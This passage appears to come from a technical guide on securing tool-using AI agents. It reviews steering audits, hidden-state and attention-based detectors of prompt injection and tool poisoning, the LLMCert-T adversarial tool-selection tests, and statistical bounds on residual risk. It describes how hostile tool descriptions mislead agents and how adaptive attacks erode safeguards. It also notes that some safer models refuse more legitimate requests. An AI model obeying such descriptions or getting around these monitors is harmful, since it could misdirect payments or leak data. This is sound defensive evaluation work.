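An intervention that fixes some wrong decisions can spoil right ones. Li and Li (2026), in *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, audited steering on a choice among four actions: call a tool, ask for more information, answer directly or decline. They didn't test which tool the model picks. A classifier read the hidden state and decided which requests to steer. On Phi-3.5-mini, it selected 293 requests:

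| Decision before steering | Requests | Right afterwards | Wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 200 | 107 | 93 |
| Right | 93 | 41 | 52 |

Steering corrected 107 wrong decisions and spoiled 52 right ones, a net gain of 55. Those 52 were more than half of the right decisions it was applied to, and another 46 wrong decisions turned into a different error. In one example, the user had given every detail needed for a flight search, but the steered model asked for more information instead of searching. With a more selective classifier, steering still spoiled more than half of the right decisions it was applied to.

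Li and Li then chose all settings for three other models in advance and ran each test once. Only Qwen3-8B met their standard for a repair. Of the 52 errors that steering changed in this model, 38 became right decisions and 14 became other errors. Steering made no right decision wrong, but it acted on only six right decisions, too few to show that it is safe. Qwen3-4B and Gemma-2-9B also improved on average, but their results were too uncertain to meet the standard.

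A spoiled decision could make the office assistant ask an employee for an invoice number that is already in the request. It could also make the assistant pay when it should have asked. The second error is much worse, so a company should count the two separately.

### Internal signs of hostile text

Hidden states carry signs of an attack, at least when the hostile text arrives in a tool's output. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect hostile instructions in the latest tool result. On eight models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, the probes scored 0.93 to 0.98 on attacks, system prompts and task areas that were all absent from their training data.

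A model can contain this signal and still follow the attacker's instructions. The probes scored at least 0.99 on the two models tested, even on attacks that another model had rewritten until they succeeded. Dong and colleagues therefore had the host insert a short warning at the start of the model's reasoning whenever the probe fired. In difficult AgentDojo settings, this cut attack success from 47.2% to 2.9% on Qwen3-8B, and from 34.6% to zero on Qwen3.5-27B. The Qwen3-8B probe also worked well on the records of agents that ran on other models, so a company using a closed model might be able to run a small open model alongside it as a detector.

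*Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (2026) found that detection works better where the model reads the tool's result than where it writes the next call. What the detector measures matters too. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, compared five methods on attacks that succeeded and attacks that failed. These are the AUROCs for two of them, on Qwen3.6-35B and then Gemma 4 26B:

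| Method | Successful attacks | Failed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker, which measures whether the model looks away from the user's task | 0.95 / 0.89 | 0.69 / 0.64 |
| PIShield, which is trained to recognise injected text | 0.64 / 0.82 | 0.90 / 0.98 |

PIShield did worse on the attacks that matter most. An average over all attacks would hide this.

The closest test to cross-tool poisoning is Wang, Zhang and colleagues' *MindGuard* (2025), which uses attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier piece of text as it writes. In a normal call, most of the weight falls on the request and on the description of the tool being called. In a poisoned call, a tool that the model isn't calling also gets a lot. For each uncalled tool $s$, MindGuard computes

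$$r_s=\frac{w_s}{w_{\text{request}}+w_{\text{called tool}}}$$

where $w$ is the attention that the call gives to each text, and raises an alarm if $r_s$ exceeds a threshold. Suppose the converter's false rule leads to a `send_email` call, with weights of 0.5 on the converter, 0.2 on the request and 0.25 on the email tool. The ratio is then about 1.1, and the alarm names the converter as the source.

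MindGuard caught 62 of 68 poisoned calls when tested on poisoned tool descriptions from MCPTox, with Qwen3-8B and a threshold of 0.9. It flagged 0.9% of normal calls made with a poisoned tool in the list, and none of the 479 calls made without one. Across five models, it correctly identified the poisoned tool in at least 95% of the attacks it caught.

The method works well against known attacks but has two gaps. It ignores calls to the attacker's own tool, so it doesn't protect against preference manipulation. It also assumes that only the request and the called tool's description should influence a call. The legitimate sentence "Call get_payee first" in the description of `pay_invoice` breaks that assumption and might cause false alarms. The researchers argue that an attacker would struggle to influence a call without drawing attention, but they didn't test attacks designed to do this.

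### What a test against hostile descriptions would need

For now, a company can use internal signals to pick out tool calls for closer inspection, and steer the call rate to control costs. A low risk score shouldn't exempt a payment from the other checks. Nobody has tested tool vectors against hostile descriptions, and MindGuard's test didn't include an attacker who adapts to the defense.

A proper test would run the same requests with three versions of a tool's description: an honest one, a hostile one, and an honest one that is about as long as the hostile one and also mentions other tools. Without the third version, a detector could score well just by spotting long descriptions or references to other tools. The hostile versions should include both false rules about other tools and wording tuned to get the tool selected.

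The tester should keep some attacks, tools and task areas out of the detector's training, and report successful and failed attacks separately. The tester should also compare the detector with entropy and the probabilities of the tool names. An attacker should then tune new tool descriptions to evade the detector.

The detector also has to run inside the agent loop, with its threshold set beforehand on ordinary traffic. The tester can then measure how many attacks still succeed, how many legitimate tasks fail and how often employees get a false alarm. If an alarm leads to steering the model towards another tool, the tester should also record which tools it then calls and how many correct choices the steering turns into wrong ones.

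Such a test needs many ordinary calls. MindGuard raised no false alarms in 479 calls, but its true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, or six false alarms a day for an agent that makes 1,000 calls a day. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 ordinary calls without a false alarm.

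## Estimating the risk that remains

Even a well-protected agent will sometimes choose the wrong tool, so a company has to judge whether this happens rarely enough. Test runs can estimate how often it happens, but the estimate holds only for models, tools, requests and attacks like those in the test.

### What to settle before testing

A claim such as "the assistant fails less than 1% of the time" means little until the company has settled four things. The table shows how Yeon and colleagues settled them in LLMCert-T, their method for testing tool selection, and which choices might suit the office assistant.

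| To settle | LLMCert-T | Office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted outcome | The agent makes an unsuitable choice at least once in ten rounds | Money or bank details go to someone the employee didn't authorise |
| Tool pool | 300 tools from a public benchmark | The eight installed tools, with their approved descriptions |
| Requests | Benchmark requests, reworded and set in a short story | A random sample of last quarter's requests |
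| How hostile tools enter | A model adds five new tools in each round | The converter's developer changes its description |

The last row affects how to read the result. If $H$ is the event that a hostile tool is in the pool, then

$$\Pr(\text{harm from a hostile tool})=\Pr(H)\times\Pr(\text{harm}\mid H)$$

A test with planted tools estimates only the risk to an agent that already has a hostile tool in its pool. The surveys of public MCP servers don't establish how likely a hostile tool is to get there, so the company should report the risk with that condition stated and not multiply it by a guessed probability.

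### Ten rounds, one result

LLMCert-T comes in five versions, called specifications, each for a different way that added tools can mislead an agent. A trial goes as follows:

1. The program draws a request and records which tool the agent picks from the original 300.
2. A language model writes five new tools to compete with that one. They have names, descriptions and schemas, but no code behind them. In some versions, a program also copies a real tool's schema or adds labels such as "v2" or "[official]".
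3. The retriever shortlists 10 of the 305 tools, and the agent's model picks one.
4. A judge checks the choice. If it violates the specification, the trial ends as a failure.
5. Otherwise, the model that writes the tools learns what the agent picked and writes five more persuasive ones, which replace the last five.

With $J_r=1$ if the choice in round $r$ is acceptable and 0 if it isn't, the result of a trial is

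$$Z=\prod_{r=1}^{10}J_r$$

A single bad choice makes the product zero. That rule is sensible for payments and leaks, which nobody can undo, but strict for a file search, which the agent could repeat.

Yeon and colleagues ran 1,000 trials per specification on each of four open-weight models: Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4 14B.

### From passes to a bound

Suppose an agent passes 180 of 1,000 trials. Its observed success rate is 18%, but another 1,000 trials would probably give a slightly different count. The Clopper-Pearson method, which dates from 1934, allows for this. For $s$ passes in $n$ trials, the upper bound $p_u$ on the true success rate solves

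$$\sum_{j=0}^{s}\binom{n}{j}\,p_u^{\,j}\,(1-p_u)^{n-j}=\alpha$$

The left side is the probability of getting $s$ or fewer passes if the true success rate were $p_u$. With $\alpha=0.05$, the bound has 95% confidence, meaning the procedure gives a bound below the true rate at most 5% of the time. For 180 passes in 1,000 trials, $p_u$ is about 0.20.

These are the upper bounds for Llama 3.1 8B, with Gemma 3 4B writing the added tools:

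| Specification | What the added tools do | Upper bound on success |
|---|---|---|
| Distractor Selection | Sound better than the suitable tools but can't do the job | 0.20 |
| Top-N Saturation | Crowd the suitable tools off the shortlist with near-copies | 0.20 |
| Privilege Escalation | Ask for administrator rights and give a reason | 0.65 |
| Abstention Trigger | Carry warnings that lead the model to refuse | 0.73 |
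| Intent Shifting | Serve a related but different request | 0.75 |

Without added tools, Llama picked a suitable tool for 77% of requests. Having to choose correctly ten times instead of once explains little of the fall to 0.20, because the abstention and intent tests also had ten rounds and their bounds stayed above 0.70. The other three models also had bounds of about 0.20 in the first two tests.

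An agent with an 85% chance of choosing correctly in each of ten independent rounds would get all ten right in only about 20% of trials, so a bound of 0.20 over ten rounds doesn't mean that the agent chooses wrongly in four out of five rounds. In the distractor test, Llama's bound was 0.50 after one round, 0.30 after five and 0.20 after ten.

In the saturation test, the near-copies pushed the right tool off the shortlist in 21% of trials with one round and in 89% with ten. The agent still passed about 18% of the ten-round trials, so another suitable tool must sometimes have stayed on the shortlist.

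The researchers also checked whether better retrieval would solve the problem. Whenever the shortlist in the distractor test had no suitable tool, they put the right one back. The bound rose only to 0.43, so the agent still failed most trials even though the shortlist always included a suitable tool.

The bound depends heavily on the number of hostile tools. In the distractor test, it was 0.39 with one added tool per round instead of five, and 0.09 with ten. A company that reviews every tool before installing it is closer to the one-tool case.

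A language model judged the choices and agreed with human reviewers in 186 of 200 cases. Correcting for the choices it wrongly passed would lower the bounds in the two hardest tests to 0.18 and 0.15. A larger concern is that all four models are small and old. The researchers tried one bigger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only on tools tuned against the small ones, and its bounds were between 0.40 and 0.55.

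### Five safeguards

Yeon and colleagues then repeated the tests with five safeguards, using Llama 3.1 8B. In each cell, the first figure is the upper bound on success with the usual added tools. The second is the upper bound when the model writing those tools also tried to get around the safeguard.

| Safeguard | Top-N Saturation | Distractor Selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Retriever that removes near-copies and lookalike letters | 0.45 / 0.24 | 0.22 / 0.19 |
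| Perplexity filter | 0.39 / 0.24 | 0.23 / 0.19 |
| SecAlign | 0.33 / 0.27 | 0.30 / 0.24 |
| StruQ | 0.27 / 0.22 | 0.24 / 0.21 |
| Monitor for suspicious phrases | 0.24 / 0.22 | 0.26 / 0.21 |

The retriever more than doubled the bound in the saturation test, but most of that gain disappeared once the added tools were adapted to it. The perplexity filter also lost most of its gain this way. SecAlign held up best, but the agent still failed about three trials in four, which is too often for a task like paying invoices.

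The phrase monitor did better elsewhere, raising the bound from 0.65 to 0.82 for privilege escalation and from 0.73 to 0.88 for abstention, where the added tools tend to use telltale wording. The researchers tried adapted tools only in the two hardest tests, so these gains may not hold against someone who knows which phrases to avoid.

### Proving weakness and proving safety

A low upper bound on an agent's success rate is strong evidence that the agent is weak under the test conditions, but a high upper bound isn't evidence that it is safe. For example, an agent that passes 5 of 10 trials has an upper bound of 0.78, but its true success rate could easily be 0.25. The phrase monitor's upper bound of 0.88 therefore doesn't guarantee that it succeeds 88% of the time.

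To approve an agent, the company needs a lower bound on success, which is the same as an upper bound on failure. The lower bound $p_\ell$ solves the mirror image of the earlier equation:

$$\sum_{j=s}^{n}\binom{n}{j}\,p_\ell^{\,j}\,(1-p_\ell)^{n-j}=\alpha$$

If every trial passes, only one term is left, so $p_\ell^{\,n}=\alpha$. The upper bound on the failure rate is then

$$f_u=1-\alpha^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}\quad\text{for }\alpha=0.05$$

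With no failures in 300 independent trials, $f_u=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx0.0099$, so the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. One failure would raise the bound to 1.6%, and three would raise it to 2.6%.

Showing that the failure rate is below a higher limit takes fewer trials. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests a different kind of AI system, says about 45 trials without a failure are needed to show a rate below 5% with 90% confidence. This method is impractical for very low limits. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing a failure rate below one in a billion would take about three billion runs without a failure.

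The 1% limit applies only to requests, tools and attacks drawn in the same way as those in the test. For example, if all the hostile descriptions in the test were in English, the result is not evidence about hostile descriptions in German.

The company also has to choose the number of trials in advance. If trial 120 fails and someone changes the system prompt, the count restarts from zero, preferably with new requests. Otherwise the company could keep adjusting the agent until it happened to pass.

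Repeating the same trial doesn't help much either. Ahmed and Abbas audited 10,200 runs, but these covered only 15 tasks. If no run had failed, the formula would have put the failure rate below 0.03% counting every run as an independent trial, but only below 18% counting each task once.

Shaikh and Montaruli ran their full set of attacks twice and got the same verdict in 93.5% of cases. This shows that their results are stable, but the second run added no new attacks. They also point out that their 9,720 runs aren't independent, because the same models and scenarios appear in every framework.

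### How small risks add up

A low failure rate for one choice can become a high one for a whole task. If each of $N$ independent choices goes wrong with probability $e$, the chance of at least one error is

$$1-(1-e)^N$$

With an error rate of 2% and 20 choices, this is $1-0.98^{20}\approx33\%$.

| Number of choices | At least one error, at 2% each | At 1% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% |
| 5 | 10% | 5% |
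| 20 | 33% | 18% |
| 100 | 87% | 63% |

As the last column shows, after 300 single-choice trials without a failure, the company could be confident of an error rate below 1% per choice and still face a risk of up to 18% in a task with 20 choices. To bring that risk below 1%, it would need an error rate of about 0.05% per choice, and demonstrating that rate takes about 6,000 single-choice trials without a failure.

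A better plan is to run 300 whole tasks and count each as one trial. The tasks also contain 6,000 choices, but the result doesn't depend on the choices within a task being independent.

### Why choices may not be independent

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, treat the simple formula as a baseline and give a more general one. If $\lambda_t$ is the chance that the first failure happens at step $t$, given that none has happened before, the chance of getting through $N$ steps is

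$$S_N=\prod_{t=1}^{N}(1-\lambda_t)$$

The chance of failure can now differ from step to step. It may rise after a mistake that isn't yet a failure, for example if a wrong file leads the agent to the wrong supplier. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls a related pattern self-conditioning, in which earlier mistakes in a model's context make later ones more likely. Its manual review found signs of this in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general assistants, and 48% on ALFWorld, which simulates household tasks. The review relied on subjective judgments about which steps were wrong.

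Agents also correct some of their own errors. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents using websites and desktop programs. The agents recovered from 725 of them without help. In the one-round distractor test, Yeon and colleagues' bound rose from 0.50 to 0.70 when the agent could see what had gone wrong and try twice more.

A shared cause can also make several choices fail together. Suppose a hostile description works on 2% of days, depending on some detail of the system prompt, and on those days misleads the agent on all 20 payments. The chance of at least one bad payment on a given day is then 2%, whereas it would be 33% if each payment independently had a 2% chance of going wrong. LLMCert-T's results show a similar dependence. If Llama had passed each round of the distractor test independently half the time, it would have passed all ten in only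 0.1% of trials, but it did so in 18%.

An attack that needs two steps is more likely to succeed when the steps share a cause. If each step succeeds 2% of the time and the steps are independent, the attack succeeds 0.04% of the time. If the same hidden condition decides both steps, the attack succeeds 2% of the time, or 50 times as often. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example to show why testing each step separately can make a system look safer than it is.

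They also calculate how the risk grows when an attacker can keep trying. In one example, a harmful task has four steps, and a tester has tried each step ten times without success. These results imply, at 97.5% confidence, that the attacker's chance of completing the whole task stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts if every failure sends the attacker back to the start, but for only 10 attempts if the attacker keeps the progress already made. Someone who publishes tools in an open registry may be closer to the second case, because a tool that users have installed stays installed while its developer tries new descriptions.

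### What an evaluator should demand

An agent that never does anything has an attack success rate of zero, so an evaluator should ask for measures of useful work from the same test. In this invented report on the office assistant, each row covers 300 independent tasks:

| Measure | Result | 95% bound |
|---|---|---|
| Harm, with a hostile tool present | 0 of 300 | Below 1% |
| Task completed, with a hostile tool present | 240 of 300 | Above 76% |
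| Task completed, with no hostile tool | 285 of 300 | Above 92% |
| Legitimate request refused | 9 of 300 | Below 5% |

The assistant did no harm, but a hostile tool reduced the share of work it completed by 15 percentage points. Each of the four bounds has a 5% chance of being wrong, so confidence that they all hold could be as low as 80%.

False refusals need their own row because safer models can refuse too much. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 on cyber-related tests in its coding agent, but also refused more legitimate ones.

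The test should include some attacks that a person or a model has tuned against the safeguard in use. For each one, the evaluator should ask what the attacker knew and how many attempts they had. An evaluator who ran only the usual added tools would have reported a bound of 0.45 instead of 0.24 for Yeon and colleagues' retriever.

The test also has to use the model the company will deploy. In one of Anthropic's attack tests without safeguards, attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 3.7% of the time against Claude Opus 5, both with extended thinking, so an estimate from the older model would have been far too high for the newer one. The success rate also depends on the kind of attack. Shaikh and Montaruli measured only 1.5% for Opus 4.8 with poisoned tools.

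Eight of the 18 model identifiers that Shaikh and Montaruli used have no date, so the models behind those names may later change. The company should use dated versions where the provider offers them and rerun the test before switching to a new one.

Changes to the tool pool call for retesting too. For large pools, Yeon and colleagues suggest a cheap check first. The company runs its retriever on a fixed set of requests before and after the change and compares the old shortlist $A$ with the new one $B$ by their Jaccard distance:

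$$1-\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

If two of the ten tools have been replaced, the old and new lists share 8 of 12 distinct tools, so the distance between them is about 0.33. The check also counts the requests whose suitable tool has dropped off the shortlist. The company repeats the full test only if the changes exceed a limit it has set. Repeating the test is practical for small models, since a thousand ten-round trials took about three and a half hours on four graphics processors.

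This check can miss a poisoned description, because a new sentence may change how the model uses the other tools without changing the shortlist. If the host shows the office assistant all eight tools every time, the shortlist never changes, so the check would never raise an alarm. In that case, any change to a description's fingerprint should trigger the full test, including tasks that never use the changed tool, such as the Harlow Print payment.
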